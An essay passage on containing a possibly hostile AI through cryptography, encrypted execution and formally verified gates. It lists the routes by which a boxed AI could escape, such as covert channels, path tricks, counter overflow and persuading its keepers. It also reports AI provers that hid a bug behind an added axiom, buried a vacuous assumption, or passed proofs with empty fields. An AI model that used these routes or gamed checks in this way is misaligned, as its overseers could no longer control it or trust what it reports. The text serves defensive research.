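Alice and Bob first move their keys offline, because AIvan could otherwise break into Alice's computer and copy the key without attacking the cipher. They then add Faraday shielding, since an offline device still emits radio waves when it uses the key. Next they adopt post-quantum algorithms, which are public-key ciphers meant to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA with a method that the mathematician Peter Shor found in 1994. As a last resort, they use a one-time pad generated from true randomness.

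| Defence | Grade of guarantee | How AIvan could still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Keys kept offline | Engineering fact | Infect a drive that someone plugs in, or persuade its owner |
| Faraday shielding | Physical law for the metal, engineering fact for the room | Find a badly fitted door or cable, or use sound |
| Post-quantum algorithm | Hardness assumption | Find a faster method |
| One-time pad | Theorem for the cipher, physical law for the randomness, engineering fact for the generator and storage | Steal or copy the pad, or read the message before Alice encrypts it |

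With the pad, Alice and Bob no longer need the post-quantum algorithm for secrecy, but the first two defences become more important. The pad is a much larger key, and they still have to keep it offline and shielded. New physics could not invalidate the proof, but it might let AIvan read the pad through the wall. Even if Alice uses the pad correctly, the machine that encrypts her message has to handle the original text and can leak it, as the 131-B2 did.

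Vermeer and Heitzenrater hope that defences will expose an attacker. This is plausible when AIvan has to break into a computer or bribe a courier, but less so when AIvan attacks the cipher, because AIvan can record the ciphertext and work on it elsewhere undetected. The one-time pad defeats this attack completely, while the post-quantum algorithm defeats it only if its hardness assumption is true.

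### Hardness assumptions against AI in 2026

In 2026, AI gave these assumptions their first serious test. The results are easy to misread because cryptographers use "attack" for everything from reading real messages to improving a formula. A practical break recovers keys using existing computers. A reduced-size result defeats a deliberately weakened or smaller version of a cipher. An asymptotic result describes how the computation needed for an attack grows as keys get longer, and may make no difference at the key lengths people use.

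*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that two RSA challenge numbers were factored in September with AI agents. Eric Lu of Cognition factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number, with the company's coding agent Devin. Stephen Weis of Anthropic then factored an 896-bit number with Claude. The previous record, from 2020, was 829 bits. Both agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics chips and ran it on idle machines, which made a known factoring method cheaper to use but did not produce a new one. Weis said that 1024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organizations with large fleets of these chips.

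Websites mostly use RSA keys of at least 2048 bits. Factoring a 2048-bit number takes roughly 35 billion times as much work as factoring an 896-bit number, according to the usual formula for the running time of the best published method. Better engineering alone is unlikely to make up that difference soon, but a better factoring method could.

Two results from July were attacks on reduced versions of cryptographic schemes. Researchers used AI to help recover keys for HAWK-256, a small version of a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which let a recipient check who wrote a message. The versions intended for real use are HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024. AI also found a faster attack on AES-128 with seven rounds of scrambling. The full cipher has ten, and each extra round makes an attack much harder, so ordinary AES traffic remained safe. Such results still matter because designers choose the number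 of rounds to leave a margin above the best known attack, and that margin shrinks as attackers improve.

The lattice papers that Anthropic published on 30 November attracted far more attention. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The related problem of learning with errors is to find a list of secret numbers from many equations that they almost satisfy. If the equations were exact, school algebra would be enough to find the numbers. But each equation has a small random error, which makes every known method extremely slow as the list grows.

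To keep keys short, practical schemes replace random tables of numbers with patterned ones built from k blocks of size n. These structured lattices are the basis for two post-quantum standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ML-KEM for setting up shared keys and ML-DSA for signing messages.

One of the four papers described a quantum algorithm that exploits the pattern. For a fixed k, its running time grows as n<sup>O(log n)</sup>, far slower than the exponential growth researchers expected. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, first concluded from news of the result that such problems "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". Once the paper was out, he added a qualification, quoted in Tsai (2026), *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, that the running time also grows exponentially in a power of k.

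That qualification protects the standards for now. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security by adding blocks while keeping n at 256, so the improvement in n does not apply to them directly. The group is a panel of outside cryptographers, several of whom Anthropic briefed two weeks before publication. It found that the attack would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations on even the smallest versions of the standards. By comparison, guessing the 256-bit secret that ML-KEM delivers would take at most 2<sup>256</sup> tries. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) likewise says the results do not break lattice-based cryptography.

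Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the other three papers support the security of lattice schemes. Anthropic also found no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on schemes without the pattern. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that the schemes without the pattern are secure, though it expects others to improve the new attack soon.

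The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis led to a second asymptotic result about lattices, this time for ordinary computers. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) prompted ChatGPT to use the refutation to derive an attack on some patterned versions of the Learning with Errors problem. Smart states that the attack is not practical, and like the refutation itself, it would have an advantage only at astronomical sizes.

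### The weaknesses nobody has published

The year's most worrying findings are the hardest to classify. On 2 December the NSA told operators of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, saying that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". In a joint statement with two other government bodies, it added that recent advances did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography.

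Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies described the weaknesses as mathematical and said they had "always existed". They also said the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the November lattice papers. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods. Both companies moved up the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

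*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects outsiders' guesses about the discovery. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the NSA's advice that it may be an attack by ordinary computers on 256-bit elliptic curves. These curves are an alternative to RSA and rely on the difficulty of working out how many times someone has added a point on the curve to itself. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", but noted that cryptographers use that word differently from most people.

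The difference between a practical weakness and an asymptotic one could be very large. The best published attack on P-256 with ordinary computers takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. Cryptographers would call an attack with 2<sup>100</sup> steps a break, yet it would still take 40,000 years at a billion billion steps a second. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that Google Chrome will stop trusting certain P-256 keys in March 2027. This fits Valsorda's guess but does not confirm it. Until someone publishes how much computation an attack needs, outsiders cannot tell whether the weaknesses are practical, asymptotic or somewhere between.

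The episode counts against using a hardness assumption as a fixed limit. The weaknesses existed throughout the years people relied on the affected systems, and no public researcher had reported them. A more capable attacker could find others, and a rogue AI would have no reason to report them.

Secrecy also makes the remaining assumptions harder to judge. Anthropic argues that systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them, but outsiders can count only the attempts they hear about. CIRG therefore asks AI companies to share which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. Sharing these results may become harder. Soghoian cites a Reuters report from 6 December that the NSA had shut down the companies' cryptography research and proposed getting a "first look" at any future findings.

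### Hybrids and replaceable ciphers

Cryptographers have responded by preparing for some of their assumptions to fail. A hybrid scheme combines two methods based on different mathematics. In the simplest version, two computers establish one secret K<sub>1</sub> with an elliptic curve and another, K<sub>2</sub>, with ML-KEM, then use

K = K<sub>1</sub> ⊕ K<sub>2</sub>

as their key. If K<sub>2</sub> stays secret and random, it hides K just as a one-time pad hides a message, even from an attacker who knows K<sub>1</sub>. The same is true the other way round. Real systems mix the two secrets in a more elaborate way for the same purpose.

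Hybrids are already common. Martin reports that ML-KEM protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, a large internet company, usually alongside an older algorithm. But a hybrid gives two layers of protection only against an attacker who finds both problems hard. A large quantum computer could break the elliptic curve, leaving only ML-KEM. If Valsorda is right in his guess that the weakness extends to the curve in the usual hybrid, ML-KEM may soon be the only effective layer against ordinary computers too.

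The other precaution is to make ciphers easy to replace, which is called cryptographic agility. An agile system can negotiate which cipher to use and has the spare memory and processing power to run a new one. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes agility as the real measure of readiness, rather than faith in any one algorithm. NIST (2026) remains confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing Anthropic's reported results, and also wants organizations to adopt those standards much faster.

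Replacing a broken cipher has two weaknesses as a defense against a capable AI. First, it protects only future messages, not those an attacker has already recorded. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt once they can. Second, defenders have to know that a cipher has failed before they replace it. In December they knew because two companies told the government.

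The NSA also warns that some devices will be difficult or impossible to update, because the algorithm that checks their software is built into the hardware. This matters for the weight enclaves in the SL5 draft, which run only software the company has signed. An AI that could forge signatures might load its own software. Designers could require two signatures based on unrelated mathematics, so that a forger would have to break both.

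### Running an AI inside encryption

Encryption normally protects data while it travels or sits on a drive. A program has to decrypt the data to use it, and anyone who controls the machine can then read it. Homomorphic encryption avoids this by letting a computer work on encrypted data and produce an encrypted result without having the key.

A one-time pad already allows a little of this. If a computer adds two encrypted numbers, m<sub>1</sub> + k<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> + k<sub>2</sub>, it gets the sum of the messages, hidden by the sum of the keys. The owner knows both keys and can subtract them. Multiplication causes trouble, because

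(m<sub>1</sub> + k<sub>1</sub>)(m<sub>2</sub> + k<sub>2</sub>) = m<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub> + m<sub>1</sub>k<sub>2</sub> + m<sub>2</sub>k<sub>1</sub> + k<sub>1</sub>k<sub>2</sub>,

and the owner cannot remove the middle terms without knowing the messages.

The computer scientist Craig Gentry found the first method that handles unlimited addition and multiplication in 2009. A simpler scheme, which he and three colleagues published soon afterwards, shows the idea. The secret key is a large odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, the owner picks a small random number r and a large one q, and computes

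c = m + 2r + pq.

To decrypt, she divides c by p and checks whether the remainder is odd or even.

With p = 101, two encryptions of the bit 1 might be 1 + 4 + 707 = 712 and 1 + 6 + 404 = 411. A computer that does not know p can multiply them and get 292,632. Dividing by 101 leaves a remainder of 35, which is odd, so the result is 1, as 1 × 1 should be. Adding them gives 1,123, which leaves a remainder of 12. This is even, so the result is 0, as 1 ⊕ 1 should be. These two operations, together with a constant 1, are enough to build any computation, including an AI model.

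The remainders act as noise that hides the bits, and they grow with every step. The original remainders, 5 and 7, gave a product of 35. Multiplying by 712 again multiplies the noise by 5, to 175, which exceeds p. The remainder is then 74, so the owner reads 0 where the answer should be 1. Gentry solved this by giving the computer an encrypted copy of the key and having it run the decryption procedure inside the encryption. This produces a fresh ciphertext of the same bit with less noise. The computer has to repeat this throughout a long calculation, which takes a great deal of computation.

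In 2010 Paul Christiano proposed using homomorphic encryption as a cryptographic box for an unfriendly AI. The keepers encrypt the AI and its inputs, and the computer runs it without decrypting anything. The AI's outputs are also encrypted, and only someone with the key can read them.

Such a box has an advantage over the sealed rooms and filters that Lampson's covert channels defeat. The computer carries out the same fixed sequence of additions and multiplications whatever the AI is computing, so the AI cannot signal by working harder or taking longer. The computer's power use and radio emissions depend on the data, but the data are encrypted and look random to anyone without the key. The AI also cannot take over the host machine by ordinary hacking, because the machine never executes anything the AI writes as an instruction. A thief who copied the encrypted weights would also need the key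 to use them normally.

All this depends on a hardness assumption. If an accomplice outside can break the encryption, the emissions and stored data become readable again. Most practical homomorphic schemes rely on patterned lattices, the same family of problems that the November attack targeted. They commonly use a few blocks with n in the tens of thousands, while ML-KEM uses n = 256. An attack whose advantage grows with n could therefore matter more for an encrypted AI than for ordinary web traffic. It is an open question whether anyone can make such an attack efficient enough to threaten practical systems.

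Speed is a more immediate obstacle. Homomorphic computation is typically between a thousand and a million times slower than the same work on unencrypted data, depending on the task and the hardware. A model that normally writes 50 tokens a second would take 20 seconds per token if it ran a thousand times slower, and more than five hours per token if it ran a million times slower. A three-month training run would take 250 years even with the thousandfold slowdown. A company has little reason to accept such a delay while its competitors run their models unencrypted.

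### A box built on a quantum one-time pad

A plan published in early 2024 would avoid both the hardness assumption and most of the slowdown by running the AI on a quantum computer under an encryption scheme by the researcher Min Liang. A proof checker would verify that the box keeps perfect secrecy. The self-taught programmer who proposed it had studied quantum computing for about a month, and expected encrypted programs to run at most three times slower than unencrypted ones.

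Liang's scheme uses the quantum one-time pad. Each qubit, the quantum version of a bit, gets two random key bits. The first decides whether to apply an operation X, which swaps the qubit's 0 and 1, and the second whether to apply Z, which reverses the sign of the amplitude for 1. If ρ describes the original state, someone without the key sees the average of the four possibilities:

¼(ρ + XρX + ZρZ + XZρZX) = I/2.

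The right-hand side describes a completely random qubit and is the same for every ρ. This is a theorem within quantum mechanics, and it gives the same secrecy as the ordinary pad.

Computing on the encrypted qubits is harder. Some quantum operations only rearrange the key bits, so the owner can keep track of them and decrypt the result later. Others leave an error that depends on the key, like the middle terms in the multiplication above. In Liang's fully homomorphic version, the computer corrects this error with operations that depend on the secret key. The box would then have to use information about its own key while the AI runs, which makes homomorphic encryption much less useful for containment.

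A better design cannot simply remove this defect. In 2014, Li Yu, Carlos Pérez-Delgado and Joseph Fitzsimons proved that a quantum scheme needs exponentially growing resources if it has perfect secrecy and can run every computation without error or help from the key holder. This rules out the combination the plan seemed to offer, but not schemes that accept small imperfections, handle fewer computations or let the key holder take part.

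The hardware does not exist either. A trillion weights at one byte each would occupy 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> qubits, far more than today's quantum computers have.

The plan's author was already pessimistic for another reason. Even if someone built the box, proved its secrecy and convinced thousands of cryptographers, the author saw about a 95% chance that a superintelligence could find a flaw. The number is a guess, but the reasoning is sound, since the 131-B2 leaked despite its perfectly secret cipher.

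### When someone decrypts the answer

Even a box that works perfectly protects the world only from what stays encrypted. Perfect secrecy does not limit how a message can affect someone who has the key, so an AI can write its keepers the same persuasive letter inside the box as outside it.

The quantum plan's author accepted this and did not intend to decrypt anything. The plan was meant to make a superintelligence less dangerous if someone insisted on running one, and its author considered even that too risky to approve. When a reader suggested that an output of 2<sup>16</sup> bits might be safe, the author replied that this was far too much. That many bits can hold 8,192 characters of plain text, or about three pages.

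Christiano was more ambitious and wanted to use the box to extract a friendly AI from an unfriendly one. The hard part is then deciding whether the AI that comes out is friendly. Keepers can make that easier by asking questions with only one acceptable answer. If they ask for the smallest prime factor of a given number, a simple program can check the reply inside the box and release it only if it is right, so the AI controls only whether it answers.

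Few useful questions have only one acceptable answer. A computer program with 100 places where two instructions would work equally well has 2<sup>100</sup> acceptable versions, and the AI can pick whichever suits it. Overseers cannot watch it choose, because the encryption that hides the AI's computation from accomplices also hides it from them. They could run a monitor inside the box and decrypt its result, but the monitor would slow the system further and would have to withstand the AI's attempts to fool it.

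The key is the other weak point. Threshold secret sharing can split it among several people so that none of them can open the box alone. But whoever decrypts one answer with the complete key can usually decrypt everything else, including the AI itself. It would be safer to keep the key inside a separate device that decrypts only approved outputs of a fixed length. The limit on what the AI can tell anyone would then depend on that device, just as the limit on an outgoing line depends on the slow transmitter.

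## Can mathematical proof confine what an AI may do?

A device that decrypts only approved outputs protects its keepers only if its program has no mistakes. Testing can reveal mistakes but can't show that none are left, because testers try only a tiny share of the inputs an AI could send. Formal verification produces a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program or design meets a written specification. The proof can cover every possible input, including those that a tester would miss but a superintelligence would think of.

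### A counter and its proof

Suppose a gatekeeper program must limit an AI to sending 1,000 characters a day. It keeps a running total t, which starts at 0. When the AI asks to send n characters, the program checks whether t + n ≤ 1,000. If so, it sends them and adds n to t. Otherwise it refuses.

The specification is that t never exceeds 1,000. It starts at 0, which is within the limit. If t is within the limit before a request, it is also within the limit afterward. When the program refuses, t stays the same, and when it sends, the new total is t + n, which the program has just checked is no more than 1,000. So t stays within the limit whatever the AI asks for and however often it asks. A statement that every step preserves is called an invariant, and much of the work of verifying a larger program is finding the right invariants.

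The proof is correct, yet the AI can still get more than 1,000 characters out. If it asks to send −500 characters, the check succeeds, nothing leaves and the count t falls by 500, which makes room for 500 extra characters. It can do this repeatedly. The program always meets its specification, but the specification limits only the program's count of characters sent, when it should limit the number that actually leave.

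The real computer may also differ from the one the proof assumes. If it stores t in 16 bits, t can be at most 65,535, and counting starts again from 0 after that. With t at 1,000, a request for 65,000 characters gives a sum of 66,000, which the machine stores as 464, so the check passes and all 65,000 characters get out. Both errors are easy to fix in a program this small, but critics of formal verification mostly point to larger versions of them.

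### Programs that carry their own proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro want computers to require a proof before they run any code. They build on proof-carrying code, an idea from the computer scientist George Necula's 1998 thesis. Such code comes with a machine-readable proof that running it will satisfy a given specification. The receiving computer checks the proof, so no one needs to know who wrote the program or why. Early uses covered modest properties, such as a program never treating one kind of data as another. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to find proofs of much more ambitious properties.

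"Provably compliant hardware" in data centers and in devices such as drones would enforce the rule by checking each program or request against a formal contract. Higher-level contracts would govern changes to other contracts, for instance by defining who votes on those changes. The hardware would erase its cryptographic keys if someone tampered with it.

Because proofs are much easier to check than to find, people can let an AI write both the code and the proof, as long as they supply the checker. The AI can make its search easier by dividing the work. If a proof of length 2n has 2<sup>2n</sup> candidates, searching for each half separately leaves only 2<sup>n</sup> + 2<sup>n</sup>. For n = 50, that is about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> candidates instead of 10<sup>30</sup>.

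Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect to prove much about neural networks themselves, which they consider too messy. They propose having a network discover an algorithm and write it out as ordinary code, then verifying that code and running it in place of the network. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of their knowledge this way. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, welcomes verified software but calls it uncompetitive as a replacement for generally capable AI. This is a serious objection to giving up the networks, but a weaker one to keeping a network and verifying the gate in front of it.

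Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only a proof of safety is enough. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A computer has finitely many states, so if no proof of safety exists, some sequence of events must violate safety, and a malicious AI may find it.

A finite machine either can be proved safe or can reach an unsafe state, because a list of every state it can reach either includes an unsafe one or is itself the proof of safety. But a machine with one kilobyte of memory has 2<sup>8192</sup> possible states, about 10<sup>2466</sup>, so a safe system might have no proof short enough to write down. If a violation does exist, it might be as hard to find as a 256-bit key. The argument is a good reason to prefer designs with short safety proofs, but it doesn't show that an AI will break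 every design without one.

### The AI as a source of arbitrary actions

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent framework, the software around it, reads some of that text as actions, such as opening a file, and carries them out. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove properties of the framework without assuming anything about the model. They use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and represent the AI as a procedure with no contents. The verifier must then account for every action of the permitted types, in any order, so a successful proof holds however capable or malicious the model is.

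The theorem compares two systems. The model M is a simple description of safe behaviour, and the implementation I describes what the framework does. Each starts in some state. At every step, a system in state s receives an action a from the AI, produces an event e, and moves to a state s′. The event is either an effect on the world or nothing. Both systems must have some response to every action. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) is true of the steps the keepers permit.

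The implementation *refines* the model if there is a relation R that pairs states of M with states of I, and a relation Q that pairs their events, such that three conditions hold:

- **R1.** The two starting states form a pair in R.
- **R2.** Whenever (s<sub>M</sub>, s<sub>I</sub>) is in R and the implementation responds to a with event e<sub>I</sub> and new state s<sub>I</sub>′, the model can respond to the same a with some event e<sub>M</sub> and new state s<sub>M</sub>′ for which (s<sub>M</sub>′, s<sub>I</sub>′) is in R and (e<sub>M</sub>, e<sub>I</sub>) is in Q.
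- **R3.** For each such pair of steps, Π<sub>M</sub>(s<sub>M</sub>, a, e<sub>M</sub>, s<sub>M</sub>′) ⇒ Π<sub>I</sub>(s<sub>I</sub>, a, e<sub>I</sub>, s<sub>I</sub>′).

The soundness theorem has two premises: the model obeys Π<sub>M</sub> at every step for every possible sequence of actions (A1), and the implementation refines the model (A2). If both hold, every step of the implementation obeys Π<sub>I</sub>, whatever the AI does.

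The proof starts with an arbitrary sequence of actions the AI might choose. Since R1 matches the two systems at the start, we can apply R2 one step at a time to build a run of the model with the same actions. That run obeys the model's policy by A1, and R3 carries the result over to the implementation.

### An agent that may read but not send

In one example, an agent is allowed to read files in a folder called /work but not to send files anywhere. It has two types of action, read(p) and send(p), where p is a file's location. The model's state is the set of files the agent has read, and the implementation's state is a log.

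| Action | Model | Implementation |
|---|---|---|
| read(p), with p in /work | Event "read p"; adds p to the set | Opens p, shows the AI its contents, adds a line to the log |
| read(p), with p elsewhere | Nothing | Refuses; log unchanged |
| send(p) | Nothing | Refuses; log unchanged |

Let R pair a set with a log when they name the same files, and let Q pair "read p" with opening p, and "nothing" with a refusal. The policy forbids sending a file or reading one outside /work. The set and the log both start empty, so R1 holds. After each row of the table they still name the same files, so R2 holds. This is true even if the agent reads a file twice, which adds a second line to the log but doesn't change the set. R3 holds because paired events concern the same file. No entry in the model column sends anything or reads outside /work, so A1 holds. By the theorem, the agent will never send a file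 through this framework.

A stricter designer would leave send(p) out of the list of actions, so that the AI couldn't express the request. Moon and Varshney recommend interfaces as narrow as the job allows. If the list instead included "run this command on the computer", an AI could use it to do almost anything, and the proof would guarantee very little.

The trusted base of a proof is everything that must work as assumed for the proof to hold in the real world. Moon and Varshney's list appears below, with ways the toy agent could fail.

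| What the proof trusts | A failure in the toy agent |
|---|---|
| The written policy | It counts any location that begins with "/work" as inside the folder |
| The relations R and Q | They treat a real transmission as "nothing" |
| No effect except through the framework | /work contains a folder stored on another computer |
| The code that turns the AI's text into an action | Some text runs as a program before the framework sees it |
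| Dafny's verifier and compiler | A bug accepts a false proof or translates the program wrongly |

In the first row, the AI could ask for /work/../secrets. This path begins with "/work", but the two dots mean "go up one folder", so the file lies outside /work. In the third row, every read sends the name of the requested file across a network. The AI could use this as what Lampson called a covert channel, spelling out a message in the names of the files it requests, whether or not they exist.

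The theorem also leaves out timing, the operating system and the hardware. Moon and Varshney advise running the framework inside an ordinary sandbox to cover them, and mention Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that went unnoticed for almost ten years.

They say that their guarantee doesn't weaken as AI becomes more capable, because the match between the specification and the running software is a fact about ordinary code. The match doesn't depend on the AI's capability, but if it has a gap, a more capable AI is more likely to find it. The soundness result is a theorem, but it doesn't prove that the AI has no way around the framework. That depends on the engineering, and a more intelligent AI is better at finding flaws in it.

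### PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small open framework for AI agents. The interface they verified has four kinds of action. Their policy lets an agent read only inside its workspace and use only approved tools, and it limits the number of steps. Dafny accepted every proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the program.

AI models wrote both the specifications and the proofs. This creates a new risk that an AI with access to the program might write a specification that merely describes what the program already does. In the normal version of the process, the step that wrote the safety property therefore received only the interface and a general template, not the program. Three automatic tests followed, one of which planted a plausible error in the proof file and checked that verification then failed.

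For comparison, Moon and Varshney also let the AI see the program. A second agent looks up documents before it answers, and the template had no field for its sensitive effects. When the AI could see the program, it noticed the mismatch and left the nearest field empty. "Every entry in this list is permitted" is true of an empty list, so Dafny accepted the proof and all three tests passed, even though the proof did not restrict those effects. Without access to the program, the AI used the field as a stand-in for the missing one and produced a meaningful proof. Moon and Varshney propose a further test to catch fields that are always empty.

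PocketFlow shows that the method works on real software, but only on a very small amount of it. Popular frameworks such as LangChain offer far more kinds of action, and each kind adds cases to the proof.

### Governable AI and the infinitely intelligent attacker

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Governable AI*, place a similar gate between an AI and physical machinery. The AI sends its commands to a controller, where a rule-enforcement module checks each one before it reaches a motor or a brake. In a self-driving car, one rule might set a maximum steering angle that depends on the speed. If the AI asks for a sharper turn, the module substitutes the maximum. For a command c in a state s, the module's output under a set of rules r is rectify(c, r, s), and the design assumes that people can write rules for which

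rectify(c, r, s) ∈ AcceptableCommand(s)

whatever c is. Like Moon and Varshney, Wang and colleagues therefore consider every command the AI might issue.

Officials and engineers digitally sign the rules and the module, using keys that never leave a special chip, on machines that stay offline and switched off between signings. The controller rejects any rule or program whose signature fails.

Wang and colleagues assume an attacker with "infinite intelligence" that has the source code of every component, can find every vulnerability and wants to cause a catastrophe. They assume that the AI runs on a separate device from the machinery and attacks only through software and networks. This excludes hardware attacks, such as a robot soldering the AI's output directly to the brakes. They also assume that people are able to write adequate rules, and they treat whether people have done so as a non-technical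 question.

Their case for cryptography is weaker than it looks. They state that even an infinitely intelligent AI could break a cipher only by trying every key. This is an unproven hardness assumption in its strongest form, and it is false for RSA, which they list among suitable signature methods. Factoring the public number is far faster than trying every private key, which is why a 3,072-bit RSA key gives only about as much protection as a 128-bit key for an ordinary cipher.

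The formal proof also takes as an axiom that two different files never have the same hash. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, often 256 bits long, and the signer signs the fingerprint instead of the file. There are more possible files than fingerprints, so some files must share one. Wang and colleagues answer that the chance of this is negligible, which is true of files chosen at random, but an attacker can search for a match. The makers of Flame, a spying program discovered in 2012, forged a Microsoft signature by exploiting matching fingerprints in an old hash function.

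The worst difficulty is with the controller's software, not the cryptography. Wang and colleagues argue that the AI can't take over the controller's operating system, because a security chip verifies the system's signature when it starts. A signature shows where software came from and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is free of flaws. An attacker that can find every vulnerability would use one in the correctly signed system. For the rule engine, they point to existing products that have run for years in demanding jobs, which is good evidence against ordinary bugs but very little evidence that the engine would withstand this attacker. To withstand it, the controller would need a proof that the operating system itself is correct.

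### How fast verified software is getting cheaper

Such a proof used to take years. A team in Australia finished verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of code, in 2009, after spending roughly 20 person-years on the proof and its tools. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) gives the effort of writing proofs by hand as the main reason verified software is still rare.

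In November 2025 Tegmark reported that AI, given only a specification supplied by a person, could write both a program and its proof for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics and programs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), the paper behind these figures, attributes the lower score in Rust partly to machine arithmetic. Proofs in Rust have to deal with numbers that wrap round, as they did in the 16-bit counter. Models had probably seen a lot of mathematics in Lean during training but few proofs about programs.

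Tegmark also said that success on an easier task, completing the proofs of existing Dafny programs, had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. The 96% figure counts a program as solved if any of the models solved it, and the best single model reached 89%. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis, notes that this test covers only local repairs and provides little evidence about performance on whole projects.

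*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on whole projects. The agents had 90 minutes per project to write and verify 43 collections of related programs in Lean, with 2,705 specifications in all. The best agent, which ran GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. The number of completed projects matters more for containment, because an attacker will look for whatever remains unproved.

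One of their sample specifications requires a newly opened bank account to have a balance of zero. If that were the only requirement, a program that erased everybody else's account whenever someone opened a new one would satisfy it. Specifications can also be impossible to meet, so Ye and colleagues let the agents submit proofs that a specification contradicted itself or that the reference program was wrong. This exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed, but it can't expose a consistent specification that requires the wrong thing.

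Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) reported a larger result in the autumn in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. They used AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating system that MIT uses for teaching, whose kernel has 6,657 lines of code. The work took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus computer rental. It also required two leading experts, who typed about 160,000 words of instructions.

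The theorem covers the exact bytes that the processor runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced them. It guarantees, for example, that if a user types "echo hello world", the system will print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. More usefully for containment, it also guarantees that the kernel's own rules hold whatever an unverified program does, and that program could be an AI agent.

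A proof checker can verify the 1.6 million lines of proof in little over an hour, so nobody needs to read them. To understand what the theorem means, a person must understand about 4,600 lines of definitions and the 21,000 lines of a standard model of the processor. That is still a lot to trust, but it is under 2% of the whole.

The theorem doesn't rule out one program leaking data to another, so an AI could still use covert channels such as the file locks on Lampson's list. It also doesn't guarantee that the system will print anything.

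The behaviour of the AI provers is another reason for care. One agent, working on a function with a bug it had not noticed, changed the kernel's code and added an axiom, a statement the checker accepts without proof, which hid the bug. In another case, the theorem about crashes assumed that the computer started with a fresh copy of the disk after every crash, so it proved nothing about keeping files safe. An agent had recorded this deep in the project's notes, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich learned of it only when they asked whether the work was finished. Of the specifications that the best agent left unproved in Ye and colleagues' tests, the grader rejected 14% as cheating. A proof checker catches bad deductions from an untrusted author, but a person still has to read the axioms and the final statement.

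Other work from 2026 points to the same fall in cost. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) estimates a reduction of roughly 20 to 40 times for a collection of security programs, though some defects remained despite the proofs. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person directing a group of AI agents took a verified design as far as a chip in a few weeks of evenings and weekends. It concludes that AI has reduced the work of producing proofs but not, by itself, the work of establishing that they can be trusted.

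### Harm is hard to specify

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) focuses on what it takes to trust a proof. Dickson accepts that AI will help with proving, but argues that the hard part comes earlier, when someone has to describe the world and what counts as harm in it.

One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that its onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed. By one analysis, software accounts for a fifth of the risk, so even perfect software would leave four fifths of it.

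Proofs about DNA would be harder still. Dickson argues that to prove a new virus is harmless, someone would have to predict what it does in a human body over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. The prediction would also have to start from measurements of the body. Scientists at Google mapped a millionth of a human brain in 2024 and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would fill 700 million two-terabyte drives. Hatfield-Dodds says that proposals of this sort would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

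Defenders of the programme can still claim, more narrowly, that a synthesizer could provably refuse every sequence on a list of known pathogens, since comparing two sequences requires no knowledge of biology. That would be useful, but it wouldn't stop an AI that designs a new pathogen.

The same difficulty arises when software interacts with systems its designers don't control. A contained AI might send an ordinary database request that triggers an unknown flaw in someone else's server. A specification that forbade this would have to describe every server the request could reach. It is much easier to prove that a program follows its own rules than that it never harms anything else.

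### Hardware that departs from its model

Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a physical machine matches the one described in the proof. A manufacturing defect or a hidden back door would invalidate the guarantee even though the proof itself was unchanged, so a guarantee about a physical machine needs thorough and continuing inspection.

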